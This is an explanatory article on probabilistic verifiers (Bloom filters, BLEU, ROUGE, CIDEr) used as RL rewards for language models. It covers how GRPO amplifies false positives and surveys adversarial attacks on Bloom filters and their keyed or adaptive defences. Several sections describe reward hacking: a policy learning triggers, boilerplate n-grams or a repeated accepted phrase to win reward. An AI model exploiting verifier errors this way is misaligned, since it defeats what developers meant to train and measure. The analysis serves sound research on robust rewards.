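# Probabilistic verifiers as training rewards and how optimization exploits them

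## How approximate checks work and how they become rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is called the reward, and the program or model that computes it from a prompt and an output is the verifier. The model being trained is the policy, treated as a probability distribution over outputs. When the verifier is a program that checks something definite, such as whether the final answer is correct or the output passes a set of tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe.

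Training calls the verifier so often that its speed and memory use matter. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sampled 64 answers to each question from a set of about 144,000, and one pass over a set of that size needs more than nine million scores. Searching a large body of text word for word that many times, or asking a person to grade each answer, is impractical. Developers therefore use approximate checks. Some are probabilistic verifiers, which save memory or time by accepting some chance of a wrong verdict. A Bloom filter, for example, tests whether a phrase occurs in a corpus without storing the corpus. Other checks count the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters) that an output shares with a reference answer, which is deterministic but still substitutes a quick measurement for a slower judgment.

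An approximate check that is very rarely wrong on ordinary text may still often be wrong on text from a model trained to pass it.

### Hashing and Bloom filters

A hash function turns an input of any length, such as a phrase, into a number of fixed size, called its hash value. The same phrase always gives the same value, and a good function spreads different phrases over the possible values about as evenly as random choice would. There are more possible phrases than values, so some phrases must share one. Two different inputs with the same hash value are called a collision.

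A program can store a set compactly by keeping only a hash value for each item. To test whether a new item is in the set, it computes that item's hash value and looks for it among the stored values. Broder and Mitzenmacher (2004) show in *Network Applications of Bloom Filters* that if each of n items is hashed to 2 log₂ n bits, two given items collide with probability 1/n², so an item outside the set matches some stored value with probability at most 1/n. For a million items, this means about 40 bits per item and an error probability of at most one in a million.

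A Bloom filter uses fewer bits but makes more mistakes. Burton Bloom introduced it in 1970 with a hyphenation program in mind, where simple rules handle most words and about one in ten needs a slower table lookup. The filter has an array of m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions that each map an item to one of the m positions. To insert an item, the filter computes its k positions and sets the bits there to 1. To look an item up, it computes the same k positions and reads the bits. If any bit is 0, the item cannot be in the set, because inserting it would have set that bit to 1. If all of them are 1, the filter returns "present".

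The filter can be wrong when it reports that an item is in the set. For example, suppose a filter has twelve bits, numbered 0 to 11, and three hash functions. Inserting "the cat sat" turns on bits 1, 4 and 9, and inserting "on the mat" turns on bits 2, 4 and 11. The hash functions map a third phrase, "a dog ran", to bits 1, 2 and 11. Those bits are all on, so the filter accepts the phrase even though nobody inserted it. This is a hash false positive, an item that appears to be in the set only because its hash values collide with those of stored items. The filter never rejects a stored item as long as nobody clears any bits.

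How often hash false positives occur follows from a short calculation, on the assumption that the hash functions place every item uniformly at random. After n insertions, the chance that a given bit is still 0 is

p = (1 − 1/m)^(kn) ≈ e^(−kn/m).

A lookup for an absent item goes wrong when all k of its positions hold a 1, so the false-positive rate is about

f ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

More hash functions give an absent item more chances to land on a 0, but they also fill the array faster. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise, k = (m/n) ln 2. At that value half of the bits are 0, and the rate is f = (1/2)^k, or about 0.6185^(m/n). Turned around, the formula gives the size of a filter for a target rate ε:

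m = n log₂(1/ε) / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 n log₂(1/ε).

Broder and Mitzenmacher also show that any structure with no false negatives and a false-positive rate of ε needs at least about n log₂(1/ε) bits, so a Bloom filter is within 44% of the smallest possible size.

Suppose a developer allows ten bits per item. The best k is 10 × 0.693 = 6.93, which rounds to 7. Then e^(−0.7) is 0.497, the chance that a bit holds a 1 is 0.503, and 0.503 to the seventh power is 0.0082. The filter wrongly accepts about 0.8% of absent items. A billion phrases fit in 1.25 gigabytes at this setting, however long the phrases are, and each further tenfold cut in the error rate costs another 4.8 bits per item. Overfilling is expensive: if the developer inserts twice as many items as planned, the same array wrongly accepts about 14%. (The formula treats the k readings as independent, which they are not quite. In the tiny case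 of one item, two bits and two hash functions the true rate is 5/8 where the formula gives 9/16, but for large arrays the gap is negligible.)

The 0.8% false-positive rate applies to each lookup, and a verifier usually makes many lookups per output. If an output contains a hundred absent phrases and the lookup errors are independent, the chance that at least one phrase passes is 1 − 0.9918^100, or 56%. A reward for having any match would therefore be nearly useless, but false matches would barely change a reward based on the share of phrases that match.

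A Bloom filter can take up far less space than the text it covers. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built one over the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes when they stored only the 10-grams that occur more than once, and would have taken up 40.5 gigabytes for all of them. They used it to stop a model from copying its training data, by choosing another token whenever the next one would have completed a stored n-gram. A reward for quoting uses the same lookup to encourage copying.

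### Overlap with a reference text

A verifier can compare an output with one or more human-written reference texts for the same task, instead of checking whether a phrase occurs anywhere in a corpus. Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output. A very short output can have high precision and low recall, and a rambling one can have the reverse.

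*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed a precision score for machine translation. The score is the geometric mean of the precisions for n-grams (runs of n words) of one to four words, multiplied by a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. Each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in any single reference. This cap reduces the one-word precision of the output "the the the the the the the", set against "The cat is on the mat", from 7/7 to 2/7. The brevity penalty lowers the score of outputs such as "of the", which has perfect precision for single words and pairs when set against the paper's three full-length references. The penalty is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference closest in length. For two words against sixteen, it multiplies the score by less than a thousandth.

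ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries from Lin's *ROUGE* (2004), emphasizes recall instead. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that the summary contains, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts have in the same order, with or without gaps. For example, against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only the pair "the gunman", but their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5.

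*CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) introduces a score for image captions, also called CIDEr. It gives an n-gram more weight if it is frequent in the image's reference captions and less if it is common across the captions of all images. The score is the cosine similarity between the weighted n-grams of the output and those of the references. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) describes a variant, CIDEr-D, which adds a cap on repeated n-grams and a length penalty to make the score harder to game.

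All of these scores began as tools for evaluation. According to *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), researchers started to train on them in the second half of the 2010s, first in translation and captioning. Until then, developers had trained a model to predict the next word of a correct text, then evaluated it with a different measure, such as BLEU. Reinforcement learning let them optimize the score they reported.

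### From a score to a trained model

The simplest way to use a verifier is to select among a model's outputs without changing the model. In best-of-n selection, a program samples n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A similar method resamples until an output passes. A developer can then fine-tune the model on the selected outputs.

A verifier's mistakes matter even when it is used only to select answers. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Of all attempts, 10% are correct and accepted and 4.5% are wrong and accepted, so 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. On a harder problem, which the model solves in 1% of attempts, 83% of the accepted answers are wrong. Further sampling does not help, because an accepted answer is equally likely to be wrong no matter how many attempts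 came before it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of faulty test suites, cites earlier work on code benchmarks that also concluded that false positives limit what resampling can achieve, regardless of computing power.

Preference optimization changes the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of outputs to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the model so that the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. A verifier can label the pairs, with the output it accepts becoming the preferred one. If both outputs are wrong and the verifier accepts one, this false positive trains the model toward whatever distinguishes the accepted output from the other, including the features that led the verifier to accept it.

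In DeepSeekMath's account DPO works offline, on outputs from the model as it was before training. Reinforcement learning of the current kind works online: the policy produces fresh outputs at each step, the verifier scores them, and the update changes what the policy will produce next. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced, is the most common method in the research on faulty verifiers. For each prompt the policy samples a group of G outputs, the verifier gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each output receives an advantage,

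A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Every token of an output with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token of an output with a negative one less likely. Two brakes limit the change. The objective clips large steps, and a penalty term grows as the policy drifts away from a reference model. The number of steps, their size and the weight of that penalty together make up the optimization pressure, which is how strongly training moves outputs toward higher reward.

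Since the advantage compares each output only with the others in its group, one wrong verdict changes every output's advantage. Suppose the policy samples four answers and only A is correct, but a faulty verifier also accepts B.

| Answer | Correct? | Reward from a correct verifier | Advantage | Reward from the faulty verifier | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
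| B | no | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| C | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

Training now reinforces B as much as A, and A has lost over 40% of its advantage. The effect is worse when every sampled answer is wrong. A correct verifier gives four wrong answers equal rewards, so all advantages are zero and the prompt provides no training signal. If the verifier wrongly accepts one of the four, that answer receives an advantage of +1.73, the largest possible in a group of four, and the prompt's entire training signal comes from the error. In general, a lone accepted answer in a group of G has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is about 7.9 for DeepSeekMath's groups of 64.

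These large values come from dividing by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting bias toward prompts on which the answers differ little in correctness, and mentions a proposal to drop the division. That would reduce the advantage of a lone accepted answer among 64 from 7.9 to just under 1. It would also weaken the signal from hard prompts on which a few answers are correct. GRPO cannot distinguish those correct answers from false positives, and Gupta and Joshi write that it "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives."

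### Errors that a policy can learn

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms that the later experiments rely on. A verifier V takes a prompt and an output and returns a reward of 0 or 1. A hypothetical verifier V* always returns the correct reward, but it is usually impractical to run or impossible to build. The oracle reward is the average score that V* would give to the policy's outputs, and it measures real performance. Training instead raises the average score from V. A false positive is an output that V accepts and V* rejects. A false negative is an output that V rejects and V* accepts, as when an answer key has "1/2" and a program that compares strings rejects "0.5". The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that V accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

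What counts as an error depends on what the reward is for. Gupta and Joshi point out that rewarding a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is appropriate if the aim is correct answers, but is a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning.

For training, the most important distinction is between random and systematic verifier errors. A random error depends only on whether the output is correct, so every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted, whatever it contains. The policy cannot learn to cause such errors by changing its wording, and the error rates stay constant as the policy changes. A body of theory predicts how this noise slows learning. A systematic error depends on a property of the prompt or the output, such as a format, a keyword or closeness to the right number. A feature of an output that makes the verifier wrongly accept it is called a trigger. A policy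 that sometimes produces a trigger is rewarded for it and learns to produce it more often, so training raises the false-positive rate.

Gupta and Joshi count a systematic false positive as exploitable only when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, since a trigger that the policy never produces earns no reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) therefore treats each false positive as a shortcut that the policy may find.

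Hash false positives don't fit neatly into this scheme. Chance determines which absent phrases a Bloom filter will accept when it is built, but the same phrases then pass on every lookup, so the error is systematic by the definition above. However, the accepted phrases share no pattern that a policy could learn from one and apply to another. This suggests that a policy could learn to repeat a particular false positive but not a style of phrase that produces them, though this is an inference from the definitions rather than a measurement.

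Most misleading matches in a text verifier are not caused by hashing. Suppose a reward is meant to show that an answer rests on a source, and the answer contains "on the other hand". The phrase is very likely in the corpus, so the filter correctly accepts it, but the match is not evidence that the answer rests on the source. This is an uninformative match. A boilerplate n-gram is one so common that it matches many texts whatever their content, and a policy can produce such n-grams at will. Given the verifier's purpose, uninformative matches are false positives of the verifier as a whole, even though the filter inside it is working correctly.

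A developer can tell a hash collision from an uninformative match by searching the corpus for the phrase, which will be missing if the cause was a collision. The two problems need different remedies. More bits per item will reduce hash false positives, and a second, exact lookup for whatever the filter accepts will remove them, but neither affects uninformative matches. To reduce those, a developer can change which phrases count as matches or how much they count. Ippolito and colleagues describe the trade-off in choosing the phrase length n for their filter, where a low value catches too many common phrases and a high value lets real copying through. Vedantam and colleagues give common n-grams less weight. Lin limits the gap allowed between the paired words that ROUGE-S counts, so that chance pairs such as "of in" do not count as matches.

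### What a stated error rate averages over

The 0.8% in the worked example is a probability over the random choice of hash functions. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) states the standard guarantee for a set and an item x outside it, both fixed in advance. The chance of a wrong "present" is at most ε, "where the probabilities are over the setup algorithm", which picks the hash functions. The guarantee also holds for items chosen without any knowledge of the resulting filter, but not for items chosen based on that filter.

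*Retouched Bloom Filters* defines the false-positive proportion as the share of all absent items that a finished filter accepts. For a large filter, this is close to the false-positive rate, but it makes the number of possible mistakes easier to see. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 runs of ten words, and a filter with a 0.8% rate accepts nearly 10^45 that are in no corpus. Most of these are gibberish, so a model that writes ordinary prose will seldom produce one. The low error rate describes how sparse the false positives are, and it holds for a model that has no incentive to produce them.

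Selection and training both increase the share of wrong outputs that are false positives. Once a program discards every output that the verifier rejects, all the wrong outputs that remain are false positives, regardless of the original rate. Training has the same effect gradually. For example, suppose that a policy's outputs are all wrong, that the verifier accepts 0.8% of them, and that each round of training doubles the odds of producing an accepted output. After ten rounds, the odds have grown 1,024-fold and the verifier accepts 89% of the outputs. The verifier hasn't changed, and its error rate on independently chosen phrases is still 0.8%. This example assumes that the policy can find the accepted outputs again, which is easy for a keyword or a stock phrase and harder for a scattered set of collisions.

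Naor and Yogev studied adversaries who make adaptive queries, choosing each one based on earlier answers. A policy doesn't plan an attack, but like these adversaries it never sees the filter's bits. In both cases earlier verdicts shape later inputs, so the independence that the stated error rate depends on no longer holds. Applying their results on data structures to language model training is still an inference, and how far it holds depends on how much a policy can learn from the verdicts it receives.

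## Attacks on Bloom filters by chosen queries

Web crawlers, mail filters, proxies and databases use Bloom filters, and strangers can often choose what these programs store or look up. Some strangers benefit from a false positive. Research on the problem ranges from attacks on deployed software to proofs about which filters can withstand an attacker.

### Filters sized for the average case

Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux (2015), in *The Power of Evil Choices in Bloom Filters*, attacked three programs: the web crawler Scrapy, the web proxy Squid, and Dablooms, a spam filter from the link-shortening company Bitly. They blame the vulnerabilities on the developers' choice of parameters, the lack of any adversary model, and the misuse of hash functions. For example, developers often shorten the output of a cryptographic hash function without considering that this makes collisions easier to find.

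*Security and Privacy of Hash-Based Software Applications* (Kumar, 2017) describes three adversaries. A query-only adversary chooses what the filter looks up. A chosen-insertion adversary chooses some of the items the filter stores. A deletion adversary removes items from a counting Bloom filter, which allows removal by keeping a small counter at each position instead of a single bit. Scrapy and Squid were vulnerable to chosen insertions and queries, and Dablooms to chosen insertions and deletions.

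Kumar assumes that the query-only adversary knows the state of the filter. If the hash functions are also public, the adversary can test candidate items offline. When w of the m bits are 1, each candidate still passes with probability (w/m)^k, the filter's ordinary false-positive rate. But the adversary can discard the failures and submit only the successes, so every query it sends is a false positive. A variant wastes time by sending items whose first k − 1 positions hold a 1 and whose last holds a 0, so the filter has to read every position before rejecting them.

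Kumar's example is a list of about 14 million known safe files that the US standards agency NIST maintains for forensic investigators and distributes as a Bloom filter. Someone with a contraband file could make small, reversible changes to it until the filter accepts it as safe. The filter's false-positive rate is about 8 in 10 billion, so the search would take more than a billion attempts on average. This slows the adversary down, but they can run the search on their own copy of the filter, where no one tracks the number of attempts.

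A chosen-insertion adversary can raise the filter's false-positive rate for everyone who uses it. Ordinary items often set bits that are already 1, so with the standard optimal k, n of them turn on about 0.72nk bits, or half of the m-bit array. An adversary can pick items whose k positions all still hold a 0, so that n items turn on nk bits and the false-positive rate rises from (1/2)^k to (nk/m)^k.

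Gerbet and colleagues trace the problem to developers who compute filter parameters for the average case. A developer who expects hostile insertions can instead choose k to minimize the worst-case false-positive rate, (nk/m)^k. The minimum is e^(−m/(en)), reached at k = m/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. The table applies these formulas to Kumar's sample filter and to one with ten bits per item.

| Filter | Hash functions | Rate with ordinary items | Rate with hostile items |
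|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 bits, 600 items | 4 (best for the average case) | 7.7% | 32% |
| 3,200 bits, 600 items | 2 (best for the worst case) | 9.8% | 14% |
| Ten bits per item | 7 (best for the average case) | 0.8% | 8.2% |
| Ten bits per item | 4 (best for the worst case) | 1.2% | 2.6% |

An adversary who chooses only the last 200 of the 600 items in Kumar's filter can still raise the false-positive rate to about 17%. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of ε in the worst case takes e·n·ln(1/ε) bits, or about 1.88 n log₂(1/ε), which is 31% more memory than the average-case formula requires.

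Worst-case parameters limit the damage from insertions but do not stop an attacker from searching privately for false positives. Kumar recommends HMAC, a standard keyed hash, as a defense against this search. Its output depends on a secret key, so outsiders cannot compute which positions an item will map to.

### A game with adaptive queries

Many attackers have no copy of the filter. They can only submit items and watch what happens. Naor and Yogev define security against such an attacker through a game:

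1. The attacker chooses a set S of n items.
2. The setup algorithm builds a filter for S, using random choices that the attacker does not see.
3. The attacker makes up to t queries, and sees the answer to each one before choosing the next.
4. The attacker names an item x* that is neither in S nor among the queries, and wins if the filter accepts it.

A filter is (n, t, ε)-resilient if no efficient attacker wins with probability greater than ε. It is strongly resilient if this holds for every number of queries t that is polynomial in n and in a security parameter λ, which works like the length of a password. An attacker can beat a standard Bloom filter with fixed, public hash functions without making any queries, by building an identical filter from S and searching it for a false positive.

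Naor and Yogev require x* to be new because of the applications they have in mind. In one, a mail server keeps a whitelist of trusted senders in a Bloom filter and marks mail from any other address as spam. An attacker can test an address by sending spam from it to a personal account and checking whether the message is marked. Each test uses up a new address, and the server can easily block an address after abuse, so a single known false positive is of little use. The attacker wants to use a few tests to find many untested addresses that will also pass. A resilient filter prevents this: if ε is 0.8%, a list of 1,000 untested addresses will contain at most about eight false positives on average, whatever the attacker learned from the earlier tests.

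In another example, a web proxy checks a Bloom filter in fast memory before it searches a slow disk for a stored page. The attacker times the responses to learn which requests cause a useless disk search, then sends many such requests to overload the proxy. Each request works only once, because the proxy then fetches the missing page and stores it.

Storing S exactly would prevent any adversary from winning the game, since it produces no false positives, but it would give up the memory savings. Naor and Yogev prove that a filter that saves memory can be strongly resilient if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given an output, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Much of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist.

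Naor and Yogev prove that resilience requires one-way functions by constructing an attack that works if none exist. The attack uses a function that takes a set, the random bits used in setup and a list of test items, and returns the test items with the filter's answers. The attacker queries random items, then inverts this function to find a set and random bits that would have produced the same answers. The resulting copy may differ internally from the real filter, but a standard result in learning theory implies that a copy that agrees on enough random items will agree on nearly all others. The attacker searches the copy for a false positive and names it as x*.

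This attack takes on the order of m/ε₀ queries, where ε₀ = 2^(−m/n) is roughly the lowest error rate possible when storing n items in m bits. At ten bits per item, that is about a thousand queries per bit of the filter, up to a constant factor. An attacker needs fewer queries against a smaller filter.

A filter that randomizes its answers still needs cryptography. It could sometimes return "present" at random, or switch after a while to a second filter that the attacker has learned nothing about. Both changes make the filter harder to copy, but Naor and Yogev extend the proof to cover them, using an attack that takes on the order of m/ε₀² queries.

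In the other direction, Naor and Yogev turn any Bloom filter into a strongly resilient one by adding a secret key of λ bits. The key selects a pseudorandom permutation, a way of scrambling items that no efficient observer can distinguish from a truly random one. The program scrambles every item before inserting it or looking it up. An attacker can still choose x but can't control its scrambled form, so each new query is effectively a random draw, regardless of the earlier answers. Memory use rises from m to m + λ bits, and the error rate rises from ε by an amount that is negligible in λ. A 128-bit key adds 16 bytes to a filter of any size. Their implementation uses the encryption instructions built into most modern processors, and they report that it is essentially as fast as insecure filters.

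That construction assumes the attacker has limited computing power. Against an attacker with unlimited computing power, they give a different filter that withstands t queries using O(n log(1/ε) + t) bits, so its memory use grows with the number of queries it must withstand.

A key ensures only that finding one false positive does not help with finding the next. It does not make false positives rarer, so someone who submits random absent items to a keyed filter with an error rate of 0.8% will still find one about once every 122 queries.

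### Which structures fail, and what keys restore

The Naor–Yogev attacker cannot add items once the filter exists, but later work gives the attacker more power and covers more structures. Clayton, Patton and Shrimpton (2019), in *Probabilistic Data Structures in Adversarial Environments*, analyzed Bloom filters, counting filters and count-min sketches, which estimate how often each item has occurred in a stream. In their game, an attacker wins by collecting more than a set number of distinct false positives during the run, instead of by naming one at the end. Their results for the traditional versions were "largely negative", but simple changes such as adding salts or secret keys gave provable security with little overhead. A salt is a random value included in every hash computation. It prevents an attacker from preparing false positives before the filter exists, but an attacker who learns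 the salt can then start searching for them, so a secret key gives stronger protection.

*Adversarial Correctness and Privacy for Probabilistic Data Structures* (Filić, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2022) covers attacks with any goal, such as raising a filter's overall error rate or making one chosen item pass. It compares a real filter, which the attacker can query, add to and even inspect, with a simulated one that behaves as though all its contents were random. If the attacker's results are nearly the same in both cases, no attack can do much better against the real filter than chance would against the simulated one.

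By this standard, neither the original Bloom filter nor the original cuckoo filter is secure. A cuckoo filter stores a short hash of each item, called a fingerprint, in one of two possible places in a table. Filić and colleagues considered a version that allows insertions but not deletions. Both filters become provably secure when keyed pseudorandom functions replace the public hash functions or process the items before hashing. Developers can use the concrete bounds in the proofs to choose a filter size that keeps the error rate under a given limit even during an attack. These changes require slightly more computation and a key that must be kept secret.

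Deletions make the attacker's task easier. Filić, Kocher and colleagues point out in *Deletions and Dishonesty* that a key makes the effect of each insertion unpredictable, but an attacker who can delete items does not need to predict it. The attacker can insert an item, see whether it helped, and remove it if it did not. Repeating this leaves a filter full of items that serve the attacker's purpose. Deleting an item that was never in the filter can also remove traces of items that are, causing false negatives, which never occur in an insertion-only filter.

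Keyed functions still limit the damage in counting filters and cuckoo filters that allow deletions, but the proof needs a new definition of honest behavior, since a state reached by trial and error does not meet the earlier one. The proof also assumes that the attacker cannot see inside the filter. Filić, Hofmann and colleagues examined the probabilistic data structures in the database Redis and found that some of its implementation choices allow stronger attacks than the generic ones already known.

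Attacks on Bloom filters can slow down databases. Google's LevelDB and Meta's RocksDB store data on disk in sorted batches and keep a Bloom filter in memory for each batch. The filters let most searches for missing keys skip the disk, but each false positive causes an unnecessary read. An attacker who can choose which keys to insert can set all m bits of a filter with k hash functions by inserting m/k keys. With random keys, this would take about (m ln m)/k insertions, or about eight times as many for a filter of 4,096 bits. Tirmazi (2025), in *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments*, inserted ten million keys and timed 50,000 searches for random missing keys. As the filters' false positive rate rose, search times doubled in LevelDB and increased eightfold in RocksDB.

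Tirmazi then added a keyed permutation to both databases. Under the same attack, this reduced the time to look up missing keys by 60% in LevelDB and 78% in RocksDB. Searches for existing keys became 30% and 6% slower, and insertions 39% and 49% slower, because the database has to encrypt every key. This overhead is much higher than Naor and Yogev report for their filter. Tirmazi suggests that hardware encryption could reduce it, and adds that it matters less when disk access takes up most of the time.

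### A stricter test

An attacker in the Naor–Yogev game must always name an item, and the filter passes if the attacker's average chance of success is low. Naor and Oved's *Bet-or-Pass* calls this the Always-Bet test and argues that it misses attackers who seldom succeed but know when they have.

Suppose a filter has a stated error rate of 1%. In one run out of 200, the attacker finds an item that is certain to pass. In all other runs, the attacker's best guess passes with probability 0.5%. The attacker's overall chance of success is just under 1%, so the filter passes the Always-Bet test. But an attacker who acts only after finding a certain item will succeed every time. Naor and Oved give the example of a system with many proxies, each with its own filter. The attacker probes all of them until some have yielded a certain false positive, then uses those false positives all at once to overload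 the system.

The Bet-or-Pass test lets the attacker decline to name an item. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (Tirmazi, 2025) gives the payoffs as 1/ε for a correct bet, −1/(1 − ε) for a wrong one and 0 for passing. An attacker who guesses at random and is right with probability ε breaks even on average, since ε × 1/ε − (1 − ε) × 1/(1 − ε) = 0. A filter fails if an attacker can expect a noticeable profit. In the example above, with ε = 1%, a correct bet pays 100 and the attacker makes a correct bet in 1 of every 200 runs, for an average profit of 0.5.

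Naor and Oved illustrate the difference with a surprise exam that a teacher schedules at random on one of the next six days. A student may bet once, on any evening, that the exam will be the next day, winning five dollars if right and losing one if wrong. If the student has to bet at some point, the expected profit is zero. A student who may decline does better by waiting until the evening before the last day and betting only if the exam has not yet happened. This happens one time in six and the bet always wins, so the expected profit is 5/6 of a dollar.

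Every filter that passes Bet-or-Pass also passes Always-Bet, but some filters pass only Always-Bet. If a filter passes Bet-or-Pass, no efficient test for an excess of false positives can distinguish its answers from tosses of a biased coin. Always-Bet guarantees only that the expected number of false positives over t different queries is no higher than for t such tosses, so false positives may still come in bursts. Naor and Oved modified an earlier construction based on cuckoo hashing to build a filter that passes Bet-or-Pass. They left open whether a standard Bloom filter would pass if keyed functions replaced its hash functions.

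Tirmazi proves that protecting a Bloom filter with a secret key can fail, even with truly random functions, but the proof covers an unusual case. The attacker queries random absent items and bets only if the filter accepts all of them. This works when every bit in the array is 1, because the filter then accepts everything. The theorem applies only to error rates below the probability of such a full array. With the usual number of hash functions, about half of the bits are 0 and a full array is extremely unlikely. Tirmazi concludes that the result holds in all practical cases, but the derivation appears to reverse an inequality. Once corrected, it gives a lower bound of 1 − m/2 on the probability that an array of m bits is full, which is negative whenever m is greater than 2. The proof therefore shows that a key cannot protect an overfull filter, but leaves open whether it can protect a filter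 of ordinary size.

Tirmazi also shows that a filter that meets the 2022 definition of Filić and colleagues passes the Always-Bet test. The reverse does not hold, because the attacker in the 2022 definition can read the filter's memory, while the Always-Bet attacker sees only its answers. A filter that stores its secret key along with its bits can therefore pass Always-Bet but fail the 2022 definition.

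### Repeated false positives and adaptive filters

If an ordinary Bloom filter accepts an absent item once, it will accept that item every time. Bender, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bloom Filters, Adaptivity, and the Dictionary Problem* that an attacker can push the observed false-positive rate toward 1 by finding one such item and querying it repeatedly. A secret key does not help, because the attacker doesn't need to predict the filter's answers after finding the item.

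The problem can arise without an attacker. Suppose a program picks one absent item at random and looks it up n times. The expected number of false positives is εn, as the stated error rate ε implies. But with probability 1 − ε there are none, and with probability ε all n lookups return false positives. The stated rate holds as an average over many filters or items, but not within any single run.

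Bender and colleagues distinguish two rates. The static false-positive rate is the chance that a particular absent item passes when nobody has queried the filter before. The sustained false-positive rate is the highest chance any attacker can have of getting an absent item to pass after any number of lookups, insertions and deletions, even if that item has passed before. They call a filter adaptive if it guarantees a sustained rate below some constant less than 1. An ordinary Bloom filter has no such guarantee, even if its static rate is 0.8%.

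An adaptive filter has to change after a mistake, so its mistakes must be detected. Bender and colleagues consider a setting where this takes no extra work. A small filter in fast memory screens requests for a large dictionary on disk or across a network. When the filter returns "present", the program searches the dictionary, and if the item is missing, the filter was wrong.

Knowing only that a "present" answer was wrong is not enough to correct it with little extra memory. Clearing one of the item's bits in a Bloom filter would make the filter reject any stored item that shares the bit, and a list of known false positives would keep growing. Bender and colleagues prove that a filter that learns only whether each "present" was right or wrong needs on the order of min(n log n, n log log u) bits to be adaptive, where u is the number of possible items. An ordinary filter needs only about n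 log₂(1/ε) bits, which is a constant number per stored item for a fixed error rate ε.

Their solution, the broom filter, uses the full set to make each repair. It gives every stored item a long hash but keeps only the beginning, called the fingerprint, in fast memory. A lookup returns "present" if a stored fingerprint matches the beginning of the queried item's hash. Suppose a stored phrase has the hash 0110 1011 and the filter keeps only 0110. An absent phrase with the hash 0110 0010 will pass. To prevent a repeat, the filter extends the fingerprint to 01101, which still matches the stored phrase but not the absent one.

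The filter cannot make this change by itself, because it no longer has the fifth bit of the stored phrase's hash value. It must identify the stored item that caused the match and recover more of that item's hash value, which requires the larger remote storage. Since the program has already accessed that storage to check the item, the extra access adds little work. The broom filter uses about n log₂(1/ε) bits of fast memory, plus a constant number of bits per item, and guarantees a sustained rate of ε for any ε the developer chooses.

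This guarantee depends on the attacker being unable to find new false positives more often than chance allows, which the keyed constructions ensure. Naor and Oved therefore call the two lines of work orthogonal, since keys deal with new false positives and adaptive filters deal with repeated ones. They ask whether one filter could both pass the Bet-or-Pass test and withstand repeated queries. In 2025, Tirmazi still lists this as an open problem, along with whether the two kinds of guarantee are formally connected.

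### From an attacker to a policy

None of this work trained a language model against a filter, so what follows is inference. A policy finds false positives differently from the attacker in these games, and it can do different things with them.

An attacker can compute public hash functions, search millions of candidates in private and submit only the ones that pass. A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, however, discovers a false positive only by sampling an output that contains one, and it usually receives a single score for the whole output instead of an answer for each phrase. It therefore probably learns less from each verdict than the attacker in the Naor–Yogev game and has little chance of reconstructing the filter. The policy also does not change a filter that holds a fixed corpus, so attacks by insertion and deletion do not apply.

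A secret key would therefore do little to restrain a policy. The key prevents an attacker from predicting which new phrases will collide, but a policy was unlikely to predict that anyway, and it will produce collisions just by sampling. If a policy writes one new phrase that isn't in the filter's set in each of nine million outputs, a filter with an error rate of 0.8% will wrongly accept about 75,000 of those phrases, with or without a key.

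Repeated queries matter more, though the Naor–Yogev game excludes them because a mail server can block an address and a proxy stores a page once it has fetched it. A training reward usually has no such limit, and each time the filter accepts an absent phrase, the reward makes the policy more likely to write it again. A phrase that the policy can add to any answer could earn a reward on every prompt. The sustained false-positive rate is therefore a better guide to training than the static rate, since a policy that has learned to include one accepted phrase in every output has an error rate of 100% on that phrase.

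An adaptive filter would remove this kind of false positive after its first use, as long as the verifier can search the full corpus whenever the filter returns "present". These searches would take more and more compute as a policy learned to quote, because more of its phrases would actually be in the corpus. Each search would also give the verifier the exact answer, which it could use for the reward instead of the filter's.

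## A Bloom filter as a training signal for quoting

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained language models to quote Wikipedia so that readers could check the answers easily. A sentence copied word for word from Wikipedia needs little checking if the reader trusts Wikipedia, while a citation may point to a page that doesn't support the claim. Their method, Quote-Tuning, uses a Bloom filter to score each answer by how much of it occurs in Wikipedia, then trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring answers. It needs no human labels.

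### Scoring answers by their matches

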